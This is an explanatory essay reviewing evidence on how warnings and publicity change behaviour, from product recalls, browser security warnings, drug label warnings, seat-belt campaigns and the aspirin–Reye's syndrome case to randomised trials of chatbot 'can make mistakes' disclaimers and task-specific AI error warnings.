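Around 1980, US manufacturers recalled hair dryers that contained asbestos. In a national survey that CPSC describes, 85% of hair-dryer owners had heard about the concern, but only 44% of those had checked their own dryer. If nobody checked without having heard, about 37% of owners checked. Roughly a fifth of those who checked found asbestos, and 85% of them stopped using the dryer. Of the 27 people who stopped, only five accepted the manufacturer's remedy, while nine threw the dryer away and 13 kept it unused.

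The publicity reached most owners, and most of those who found asbestos acted on it, often in a way that official recall statistics would miss. The largest drop-off was among owners who heard the publicity but did not check for asbestos.

The later steps are also harder when a product is useful. When Corning recalled electric percolators in 1976, its advertisements reached 78% of US households, but only 44% of owners knew about the recall and 15% said they had acted on it. Nearly half of those who kept their percolator said one reason was that they didn't have another. This is consistent with Davis's work on software, since the recall did not make the percolator less useful.

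A direct message may work better than general coverage because it is harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem. In 1981 a consulting firm surveyed 850 owners of gas water heaters, some of which had a faulty control valve. Of the owners who heard about the fault only through the media, 57% checked their heater, compared with 74% of those who also received a letter. The letters were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the second group had heard the message twice.

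### A warning that changed behaviour

The best evidence that a warning can change an established habit comes from cigarette labels. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California to two groups for four weeks. Half had packs with pictures of the harm from smoking on the top half of the front and back, and the rest had packs with the usual text warnings on the side.

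During the trial, 40% of smokers with pictorial warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. These effects are small, but smoking is very hard to give up, and even a small effect matters when tens of millions of people smoke. The four-week trial was too short to show whether the quitters relapsed or whether smokers would stop noticing the pictures.

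The trial is partial evidence against a strong reading of Santos and Gendler's claim that knowledge does little to change behaviour. American smokers had seen health warnings on packs for half a century, so they can't have learned much from the pictures. The pictures made a familiar danger vivid many times a day, each time a smoker reached for a cigarette. A newspaper story about AI hallucination isn't repeated like this, and people read it when they have no AI answer in front of them.

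### Warnings in the browser

Browser warnings are the closest of these cases to chatbots because they interrupt people who are using a computer for something else. A browser may warn that a site contains malware or is a phishing site. It shows an SSL warning if it can't confirm that the connection to a site is secure. Sometimes an eavesdropper is responsible, but often the owner has set up the site incorrectly.

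Early laboratory studies suggested that most users ignore browser security warnings. In one, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked through SSL warnings, depending on the browser and the site. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed to real users in May and June 2013. Users clicked through between 9% and 23% of the malware and phishing warnings, 33% of Firefox's SSL warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

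Participants in these laboratory trials behaved less safely than they would at home, the opposite of the usual worry about trials of safety advice. In one of the earlier studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had encouraged them to click through the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. A laboratory trial of a chatbot warning could also make users seem less cautious than they are at home.

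False alarms probably explain some of the gap between types of warning. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes by website owners. A user who had clicked through a dozen SSL warnings without trouble had reason to ignore the next one.

Bypassing Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, while bypassing Chrome's took one. Firefox also saved a user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who used the same badly configured site every day would therefore count once in Firefox's figures and many times in Chrome's. The number of clicks can't fully explain the difference in bypass rates, because Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often.

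Akhawe and Felt also found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more than others did, though they used a rough measure of skill, which was whether someone chose a test version of the browser. If the pattern is real, it contradicts the expectation that better-informed users are more likely to obey warnings. Some of these users may have correctly recognized false alarms.

Google then redesigned its SSL warning. The old text said that a certificate came from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes a replacement titled "Your connection is not private", with a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The researchers wanted users to understand the source of the threat, which data were at risk and how likely a false alarm was, or at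 least to turn back if they did not understand.

The new text failed to make the browser warning well understood. Across 7,537 survey responses, it slightly improved understanding of where the threat came from, but overall comprehension remained low for every browser's warning. Behaviour still changed a great deal. In a field experiment, the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, and after the warning's public release, that share rose from 37% to 62%.

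Felt and colleagues credit the layout, which they call opinionated design. A bright blue button took the user back to safety, while the option to continue was a dull grey link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The designers had made the safe action the easy one, as the researchers at the racquetball courts did with the box of goggles. Such a warning is partly a change to the product. One drawback, which the adherence figure does not show, is that some of the additional people who turned back were leaving safe sites.

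### Fading attention

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the visual-processing areas of the brain dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling with later ones. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed between showings.

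A person whose brain responds less to a familiar warning may still recognize it at a glance and act on it. Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar label can call a hazard to mind even when people pay it little conscious attention. Behaviour is therefore a better test than brain activity. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Users heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

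Varying a warning's appearance slows habituation, at least over a few weeks, but doesn't make the warning more informative. If the permanent notice under a chatbot's answers changed colour every day, users might look at it more often but still not know which sentence to check.

### From drain cleaner to chatbots

People in these studies were most likely to comply when obeying took almost no effort. This finding has the best support, from laboratory and field experiments and a meta-analysis. There is also good evidence that timing matters, mainly for whether people notice a warning. The evidence that warnings work better when false alarms are rare comes largely from a comparison between browser warnings that also differed in other ways. Specific wording improves understanding and makes people judge the danger to be greater, but there is less evidence that it changes behaviour, and Google's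 redesign worked without improving understanding much.

Chatbot mistakes are harder to warn about than these hazards. Drain cleaner is always caustic, so gloves are always the right precaution, and a browser can check a web address against a list of known phishing sites. A chatbot's false answers look like its true ones, and its maker has no list of false sentences to check them against. The easy solution is a general notice that the tool can make mistakes, with no indication of where. This notice appears on correct answers as well as wrong ones, so users experience it much like a browser warning that is usually a false alarm.

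Suppose a chatbot gives an office 1,000 answers for internal memos, 50 of them wrong. Under the earlier assumptions about memos, an answer is worth checking only if its chance of being wrong is above about 28%. A notice under all 1,000 answers leaves that chance at 5%, so the staff are right to ignore it. Now suppose that software could mark 100 doubtful answers, of which 40 were wrong. Those would be worth checking, and the other 900 would contain only ten errors, about 1.1%. The same staff could therefore look careless or careful depending on which warning they saw. They might still miss the ten unmarked errors, and might trust those answers more because the software hadn't marked them.

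Users also have to respond differently to browser and chatbot warnings. A browser user can comply by pressing a button, and she is safe even if she didn't understand the message. Google could raise compliance by 25 percentage points with a better layout because the safe choice required no judgement. A chatbot user has no equivalent button. If she is given a summary of a long contract, for example, she must either discard it, though it is probably right, or find any errors herself.

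The product research applies more directly where a check is a fixed routine. Looking up every citation before filing a document resembles putting on gloves, because a lawyer does it each time and can see whether a colleague has. The racquetball results suggest that whether she does it still depends a good deal on whether the legal database is already open on her screen.

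## What publicity changed in medicine and road safety

In natural experiments in medicine and road safety, publicity changed behaviour in some cases and had little effect in others. Warnings about two drugs did little to make doctors use them more safely, and television advertisements failed to get drivers to wear seat belts. But hormone therapy prescriptions fell sharply within months of a single trial result, and American parents largely stopped giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox.

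### Two drugs that doctors went on misusing

Cisapride, a heartburn drug sold in the United States from 1993, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances. In June 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that patients should not take it if they had a disease that made such disturbances more likely or took a medicine that interacted with it, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. The FDA had this information added to the boxed warning on the label, and the manufacturer sent a letter to health professionals.

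Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared the year before this warning with the year after it, using records from two managed-care organisations and a Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at the first organisation, from 30% to 28% at the second and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. They concluded that the warning had "no material effect" on such use.

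Yearly averages can hide a short-lived response. If dangerous use had dropped by eight percentage points for three months and then returned to its old level, the yearly figure would also have fallen by two points. Doctors may also have prescribed cisapride less to everyone, which would not change the share of use that was dangerous. The number of users in the study fell by about 10%, from 24,840 to 22,459, although enrolment in the three schemes may also have changed.

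Experiments by Barron and colleagues suggested that safe experience weakens a later warning, so the cisapride warning should have better protected patients who started the drug after it was issued. But Smalley and colleagues found only minor reductions among these patients. Their doctors, however, may have prescribed the drug for years without seeing any harm.

The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills describes a study of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions written after the first warnings appeared on the label. In 4,414 cases, the patient was also prescribed a drug that the label said not to combine with cisapride. The same doctor had prescribed both drugs in half of those cases, so doctors not knowing what other doctors have prescribed explains only part of the problem.

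In January 2000 the FDA told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and to record the patient's heart rhythm first (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). Two months later the manufacturer announced that it would stop marketing the drug in July. By the end of 1999 the FDA had received 341 reports of heart rhythm abnormalities in cisapride users, including 80 deaths (Pharmaceutical Online, 2000, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*). After marketing stopped, patients could get the drug only through a restricted programme, and only certified doctors could enrol them, according to the Cleveland Clinic. The programme supplied the drug only to patients who had been screened, whereas the 1998 warning had relied on every doctor to screen every patient.

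Troglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Rezulin, occasionally destroyed the liver. The FDA responded with letters and label changes asking doctors to test patients' livers before treatment and regularly during it. By 1999, patients were supposed to have 12 tests in the first year. Graham and colleagues measured the result in a 2001 study, summarised in Worst Pills, Best Pills. The share of patients who had some liver testing before treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%, so the warnings had some effect. But in the last period studied, only 33.4% of patients had a follow-up test after one month, and 13% had one after five months of continuous use. Fewer than 5% had all the required tests.

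Even careful people find it hard to complete a long series of precautions. A doctor who remembers each test 90% of the time will complete a series of 12 tests for about 28% of patients (0.9¹²).

Monthly blood tests might not have saved many livers, even if patients had taken every one. According to *Troglitazone-induced liver failure*, the damage probably became irreversible within a month in most patients. If a blood test could have detected the damage only in the ten days before that point, testing every 30 days would have caught one case in three.

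*Troglitazone (Rezulin) and hepatic injury* (2001) nevertheless found that reports of patients hospitalized with liver disease and jaundice fell over the drug's three years on the market, from 16.0 to 6.1 and then 3.6 per 100,000 person-years. It also counted 470 articles in the general press that mentioned liver damage from the drug, and suggests that this publicity may have led doctors to choose and manage their patients better. So few patients were fully tested that the required monitoring can hardly explain most of the drop. Doctors may have avoided prescribing the drug to people with liver trouble, or stopped it at the first sign of jaundice. They may also have become less likely to report a side effect that was already well known. The manufacturer withdrew troglitazone in March 2000 at the FDA's request.

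### Seat belts, from advertisements to laws

In a study published in 1974, Robertson and colleagues ran a rare controlled test of publicity, using messages about seat belts. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Safety Belt and Child Restraint Usage Programs* (Nichols, 1982) describes the design. The study used a community where two television cables served different households. For nine months, one cable carried well-made seat belt messages, shown more than 100 times a month on average, while the other carried none. Observers then recorded whether drivers were wearing belts and found no difference between the two groups.

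Other American campaigns did slightly better. Nichols reports that belt use in south-east Michigan rose from 12.4% to 16.8% after nine weeks of advertising that cost nearly $900,000. In the Californian town of Salinas, belt use at low speeds rose from 10% to 14% during a campaign and fell back as soon as it ended. In Bakersfield, which had no special campaign, it rose from 9% to 16%.

Campaigns looked more effective when judged by attitudes and self-reports than by roadside counts. After a campaign in Oakland County, Michigan, 86% of residents who recognised its slogan said they believed in seat belts, compared with 79% of those who did not. But only 24% of those who recognised the slogan said they always wore a belt, compared with 29% of those who did not. In Loudoun County, Virginia, teachers gave children about three hours of lessons on seat belts over a month. The share who said they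 buckled up most or all of the time rose from 13% to 28%, while the share observers saw wearing belts rose from 6.1% to 9.9%.

This gap makes one of the more encouraging recent trials harder to interpret. *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt to six weeks of automated text messages or to a control group. At the end, 41% of the text message group and 20% of the control group said they always wore one. Repeated personal prompts may well work better than advertisements, but the trial did not observe whether participants actually wore their belts.

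Drivers' own experience makes seat belt advertisements less persuasive. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On almost every trip, therefore, a driver who doesn't bother with a belt saves the effort and comes to no harm. Over 40,000 trips, roughly 50 years of driving, the same risks add up to about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

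Slovic and colleagues gave 79 people either the single-trip figures with an argument against wearing seat belts or the lifetime figures with an argument for wearing them. Of those who read the lifetime figures, 39% expected to use belts more, while only about 10% of the other group expected any change. The researchers doubted that good intentions would last through thousands of safe trips. Waller, Li and colleagues later tested messages about risk by observing drivers and found no effect on belt use (*Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*, 1983).

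British campaigns had more success. According to Nichols, publicity alone raised seat belt use from 12% in 1971 to between 30% and 35%. The law that made belts compulsory in January 1983 had a much larger and faster effect, raising use from 40% to over 90%, according to *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a chapter of *Traffic Safety and the Driver*.

American seat belt laws had weaker effects. In many states, the police could fine an unbelted driver only if they had stopped the car for another reason. By the late 1980s, average belt use was 50% in surveyed cities with a law and 33% in those without one. Belt use typically jumped when a law took effect and then partly fell back. Stricter enforcement raised it again.

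Publicity also helped bring about the belt laws. Nichols credits campaigns in Australia, Sweden, France and Ontario with making them easier to pass and introduce. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, support for a belt law rose from 34% to 44% during a six-week campaign. In the study by Slovic and colleagues, 78% of those who saw the lifetime figures favoured compulsory protection, compared with 54% of those who saw the single-trip figures. A campaign may therefore make voters and legislators more willing to accept a law even if it hardly changes how drivers behave.

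From the late 1980s, US rules also required carmakers to install automatic restraints, such as airbags, which work without any action by the driver. Product-liability law likewise generally favours a safer design over a warning. Publicity was sometimes a stopgap until a better design became common. Australian officials, for example, ran television advertisements about adjusting belts properly because, as *The Use of Television Publicity to Modify Seat Belt Wearing Behaviour* explains, improved belts would take many years to reach most cars.

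Even when publicity or a law does change behaviour, the benefit may be smaller than the number of converts suggests. Suppose a worn belt prevents a share E of driver deaths, and belt use rises from u to v. If belted and unbelted drivers crashed equally often, deaths would fall by

E × (v − u) / (1 − E × u)

If seat belts reduce a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 41%, the value used in the chapter on belt laws, raising belt use from 20% to 40% would prevent 8.9% of deaths. But unbelted drivers are about 53% more likely to crash, and the most careful of them are the first to start wearing belts. Adjusting for this lowers the chapter's estimate to 6.7%. Publicity about chatbots may also mainly reach careful users. If the people who start checking chatbot answers after a news story already made few mistakes, errors will fall by less than expected from the increase in checking.

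### Hormone therapy after July 2002

For decades, women had taken hormones after the menopause, partly because doctors believed that hormones improved long-term health. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, published a randomised trial which found that combined oestrogen and progestin tablets raised the risk of cardiovascular disease and other harms.

In *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004), Hersh and colleagues tracked the prescriptions that US pharmacies filled. The yearly total rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, enough for about 15 million women, and stayed level until June 2002. It fell month after month once the trial results came out. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined tablet, were 66% lower than a year earlier, and those for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen,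 were 33% lower. The researchers projected 57 million prescriptions for 2003, slightly fewer than in 1995.

Use of the type of tablet that the trial had tested fell twice as far as use of the other, which makes it more likely that the trial caused the fall. A general loss of interest in hormones, or a change in insurance rules, would probably have affected both about equally. Some women who took Premarin also took progestin separately, so part of the fall in Premarin may have come from women to whom the results directly applied.

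Prescription data can't show whether women or their doctors decided to end treatment. A woman could stop taking her tablets after reading the news, or her doctor could decline to renew the prescription. Neither needed the other's agreement, which may help explain the speed of the change.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from a viral infection. Studies published between 1980 and 1982 linked it to aspirin. *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 Through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) reports that cases fell from 555 in 1980 to an average of just under 100 a year in 1985 and 1986, no more than 36 a year from 1987 to 1993, and no more than two a year from 1994 to 1997. Almost a third of the patients whose outcome was known died.

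Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*, compared this decline with the amount of press coverage. Newspaper and magazine articles on aspirin and Reye's syndrome rose from almost none in 1980 to more than 30 in 1982, when the surgeon general issued an advisory, and peaked again in 1985. Warning labels became compulsory only in 1986, after much of the fall in cases, so publicity rather than the label must account for most of whatever effect the warnings had.

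The campaign succeeded despite organised opposition. A group of paediatricians financed by the aspirin industry sued to stop the government's information campaign. About half a million pamphlets meant for supermarkets stayed in a warehouse after lobbying and threats of legal action. Soumerai and colleagues think these disputes helped keep the subject in the news.

Doctors and parents both moved away from aspirin for children. *National patterns of aspirin use and Reye syndrome reporting* found that purchases of children's aspirin fell sharply between 1980 and 1985. Doctors increasingly recommended acetaminophen (paracetamol) for flu and chickenpox. By 1986, in a survey that Soumerai and colleagues cite, 91% of paediatricians and 98% of pharmacists no longer recommended aspirin for children with fever or pain.

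Parents could avoid giving aspirin without knowing about the danger. In a 1985 telephone survey of 1,155 parents, only 53% knew that children with flu or chickenpox should not have aspirin, yet aspirin made up only 6% of the medicines that parents reported giving for chickenpox. More than half said they would give only what their doctor recommended for these illnesses. A parent who had missed every news report could therefore still buy acetaminophen on the advice of a doctor or pharmacist who had heard the news.

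### What before-and-after figures leave open

A fall after a warning doesn't prove that the warning caused it. Researchers usually extend the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the warning, then compare that with the later figures. This works well for hormone therapy, because prescriptions had been level for about three years, but less well for Reye's syndrome, which rose and fell with epidemics of flu and chickenpox. The usual starting point, 1980, was a peak, so some decline was likely anyway. But the peak can't explain most of the fall. Doctors reported between 250 and 550 cases a year in the early years of monitoring, and even compared with 250, a total of 36 is a drop of about 86%.

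BMJ Best Practice lists the drop in aspirin use as one possible reason for the decline in Reye's syndrome, along with earlier over-diagnosis, better tests for metabolic disorders and less influenza. Doctors also became better at distinguishing the syndrome from several inherited disorders that look much like it. Reporting was voluntary, and interest in reporting cases may have faded, though Belay and colleagues consider this effect far too small to explain the decline.

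Blood tests help separate these explanations. Among the patients tested for salicylate, the class of substances that includes aspirin, the share with a detectable level fell from 83.9% in 1981–86 to 67.2% in 1987–97. Less flu or less reporting should have reduced cases with and without aspirin about equally. Better diagnosis should mainly have removed cases unrelated to aspirin, which would have raised the share. The fall suggests that cases involving aspirin declined faster than other cases, although only 64 patients were tested in the later period.

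Comparison groups provide further evidence. Doctors prescribed less aspirin to children between 1980 and 1985, but prescriptions for adults, to whom the warning did not apply, did not fall significantly. Cases of Reye's syndrome also fell in the British Isles after the warning there in June 1986. A cause specific to the United States in the early 1980s could not have produced the declines in both places.

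For most warnings the evidence is weaker. When the FDA warned against combining the heart drug clopidogrel with certain stomach medicines, new stomach medicines, a cheaper generic version and a rival heart drug reached the market at about the same time, so *Changes in Practice Patterns of Clopidogrel in Combination with Proton Pump Inhibitors* could not isolate the effect of the warning. Campaigns that come with police enforcement pose a similar problem. A review, *Using media to impact health policy-making*, found better compliance after Nevada's "Click It or Ticket" seat-belt campaign, but the figures didn't separate the effect of the advertisements from that of the tickets.

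Before-and-after data are also better evidence that a warning failed than that it worked. If practice barely changes after a warning, either the warning had little effect or something else happened to cancel it out, which would be a coincidence. But a large change may have several causes.

### Why some publicity worked

The five cases differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Seat belts | Cisapride | Troglitazone | Hormone therapy | Aspirin for children |
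| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change after publicity | Small in the US, larger in Britain | Very small | More first tests, few later ones | Large | Large |
| Substitute | None | Other drugs, not equally good for every condition | Other diabetes drugs | Stopping, or a lower dose | Acetaminophen, equally cheap and available |
| What people had to do | Buckle up on every trip | Screen every patient | Test every patient regularly | Stop or taper off | Choose a different medicine |
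| Who controlled access | Driver | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor, though the patient could stop | Parent, often on a doctor's advice |
| How visible the harm was | Crashes, usually other people's | Rare deaths | Rare liver failure | Mainly in trial statistics | A child suddenly in a coma |
| Enforcement with the publicity | None before the laws | None | None | None | None for parents |

Enforcement can't explain the two successes, because neither involved any. But it mattered a great deal for seat belts, where publicity had achieved only part of what the law did. Professional control doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either, since doctors helped spread the aspirin warning but also controlled access to cisapride and troglitazone. Visible harm probably helped keep Reye's syndrome in the news, but hormone prescriptions fell even though doctors couldn't tell which of their patients'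 heart attacks the hormones had caused.

Having a substitute seems more important. Soumerai and colleagues attribute part of the success with aspirin to the ease of switching, since habit was the only barrier. Substitutes also existed for many cisapride patients, but doctors first had to notice whether each patient who needed the drug was at risk.

The clearest difference between the cases is that publicity worked when people could deal with the danger by making one decision, and mostly failed when they had to stay alert. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, but broader research suggests the same. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* cites a meta-analysis in which public health advisories often led to less use of a drug but only brief increases in monitoring. The British seat-belt campaigns are a partial exception, perhaps because buckling up can become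 automatic, while screening a patient for a dangerous combination of drugs always takes some thought.

Clear instructions also help. UK regulators warned in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, which used Scottish prescribing data, found much stronger evidence of an effect for the first warning than for the second. The study links the difference to how the regulators designed and distributed the two warnings, and cites earlier research in which warnings worked better if they specified exactly what prescribers should do.

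People may also stop when they should not, because stopping is easy. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* reports a 38% fall in use of the stop-smoking drug varenicline after FDA warnings. The researchers think the decline may have harmed public health, because smoking is so dangerous. They could not, however, separate the effect of the warnings from other influences on prescribing.

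"Check everything a chatbot tells you" is like the troglitazone advice, because users must repeat it for every answer and usually find nothing wrong. "Search for court cases in a legal database instead of asking a chatbot" is closer to the aspirin advice. It names one task and a substitute that many lawyers already have, and a law firm can make it a rule. Publicity about invented citations should therefore move lawyers' case searches to a database more readily than it makes them check a chatbot's summaries, for which the only substitute is reading the documents.

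## Trials of warnings about AI errors

Most chatbots warn users with a single line on the screen. ChatGPT's is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Several randomised trials have tested this line or a similar one, and a few studies have tested warnings that name the kind of task an AI tends to get wrong. These studies resemble chatbot use more closely than studies of seat belts or drain cleaner do, but most sessions lasted only about 10 or 15 minutes.

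### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other diagnosis and could change their answer. A random half saw the warning displayed prominently with this feedback. Students changed 15.3% of diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it.

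Kıyak and colleagues think the warning failed because the students already gave little weight to ChatGPT's advice. They measured the weight of advice, which is 0 if people ignore an adviser and 1 if they adopt the advice completely. It averaged 0.15 in this trial, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. People who already discount a source heavily may not discount it further after a warning. The result is therefore weak evidence about users who trust chatbots more than these students did.

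The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut the rate of changed diagnoses to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. Every case fitted both diagnoses by design, so a student who switched was not making a mistake, and the trial can't show whether a warning protects people from bad advice, only whether it makes them take less advice. The warning may have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

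In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 Americans rated 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, all written by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Six were true, six contained subtle falsehoods that the researchers had asked the model to add, and six contained glaring ones. One of the glaring falsehoods changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green". For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

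Participants who saw this general warning recognized 31.8% of the subtle falsehoods, compared with 25.3% in the control group, and 57.4% of the glaring ones, compared with 48.4%. They rated the true answers as highly as the control group did, so they had not become suspicious of everything. This result is unexpected on Santos and Gendler's view that knowing about a bias does little to help people resist it.

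The improvement was small, however. Suppose an office receives 1,000 answers, 50 of them subtly wrong. At the rates in this trial, the warning would raise the number of errors that staff recognize from about 13 to 16. With or without the warning, more than 260 of the 950 correct answers would not be rated as accurate. The trial asked all participants to judge the accuracy of each answer, which people rarely do when they use a chatbot for a task. Warned participants clicked "dislike" on false answers more often than unwarned participants did, but they were just as willing to like or share them.

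Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, studied what people do with advice after thinking about a problem themselves. They recruited 400 people for two difficult tasks: answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the model GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

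One group received plain advice, and another received the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the words that the model was least sure of in red or pink. A fourth saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it. These are the results for LSAT questions on which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice (%) | Followed wrong advice (%) | Ratio |
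| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66 | 56 | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71 | 44 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words in colour | 52 | 38 | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58 | 37 | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice. Only the reminder raised the ratio by a statistically significant amount (p = .04). Colouring the words and leaving out the answer both reduced overreliance. Participants in those groups also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance.

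In the jar task, no measure made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad, but the reminder reduced how often they adopted a bad estimate outright, from 32% of cases to 21%. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures reduce overreliance but generally do not make people better at judging advice.

The reminder's success on the LSAT questions is an exception to that conclusion, and it may be a fluke. The trial tested three measures on two tasks. Even if none of them worked, six independent tests would produce at least one result below p = .05 about a quarter of the time. The groups' final scores on the LSAT questions also did not differ significantly. But the reminder had a sensible effect on confidence as well. People who got the reminder and followed the AI's advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Across all four groups combined,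 by contrast, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

An AI that is wrong half the time also makes caution look more useful than it would be with a better model. Suppose an AI contradicts a user 100 times. If it is right 50 times and the uncertain words are coloured, she would lose seven right answers and avoid nine wrong ones, at the rates in the table. If it is right 90 times, she would lose about 13 right answers and avoid about two wrong ones. A measure that makes people less willing to follow any advice therefore does more harm as models improve. The reminder would help in both situations, if its effect on the LSAT questions was real.

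### Lower trust and the same influence

A news story about hallucination, unlike a one-line warning on the screen, may explain why the tool goes wrong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested a message of this kind with 1,223 Americans in all. Participants read a misleading article, written by ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everybody. Some first read a passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and can make false claims. In the first experiment, another group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article.

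The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce their agreement with the article's claims. The disclaimer changed neither trust nor agreement.

In the first experiment, a statistical test gave moderate support to the idea that the warning had no effect on agreement. The second experiment used an article full of invented experts and statistics, and a longer warning about exactly those things. Agreement was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower with the warning than without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .07). A more detailed warning may therefore have had a small effect.

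In the second experiment, some participants instead read a short correction after the article. The correction described the arguments as "fact-checked and found to be misleading" and summarized the main criticisms of the theory. It did reduce agreement significantly, by about a third of a standard deviation, although its effect did not differ significantly from the passage's. People who read both the passage and the correction did not differ significantly in agreement from those who had never seen the misleading article.

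Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the passage had become more sceptical but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. This explanation fits Witte's theory that a warning needs to tell people something effective they can do. It also suggests that publicity can achieve only so much, because a correction requires someone who already knows what is wrong. A fact-checker can correct a published article, but nobody reviews a chatbot's answer to one person's question about her pension.

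The experiments measured agreement with statements about economic policy, which depends partly on political views, and nobody had to act on the article. A person deciding whether to submit a document might respond differently. Even so, the passage resembles press coverage of hallucination more closely than any other warning in these trials, and it mainly affected what people thought of AI in general.

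### Warnings that name a task

Chi B. Vu and colleagues at Boston University tested warnings about specific weaknesses of ChatGPT. They told students that it tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks to do with it. According to Scientific American, students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's output on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. The magazine does not report the number of students or the rates of checking, so the size of the first warning's effect is unclear.

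Some students said they had trusted AI's mathematical abilities before the trial. Others said they checked less often because of the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. Vu told the magazine that the message was "overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks".

Both reasons fit the checking formula, since confidence in the AI lowers a student's estimate of the error rate and a deadline makes the time for each check harder to spare. The summaries may also have been easier to check, since a student can compare a summary with the source but may have to redo a long calculation from the beginning. Familiarity could have mattered too. Invented sources are probably chatbots' best-known failure, so the warning about them matched what many students had already heard.

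A significant effect on one task and a non-significant effect on the other don't prove that the warnings worked differently on the two tasks, especially without the figures. Some of the students who trusted AI with mathematics may also have been right to do so. Models improve faster at some tasks than at others, so a warning that names a task can go out of date. An outdated warning wastes people's time and makes them less likely to believe the next one.

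In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong had earlier tested more precise information about an AI's weaknesses. They gave 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third of the participants worked alone, and another third had help from an AI described as 90% accurate. The rest had the same help, plus notes on the AI's weak points. Ten of the 30 items were of types on which the AI performed much worse than usual, and a note beside each gave the AI's accuracy for that type.

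The notes could raise the accuracy of people and AI working together, because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items with notes and tended to follow it more on items without them. A general warning can't easily have the second effect, because it gives users no reason to be more confident about any answer. Ideally, publicity about AI failures would also lead people to check risky answers and save their effort on the others.

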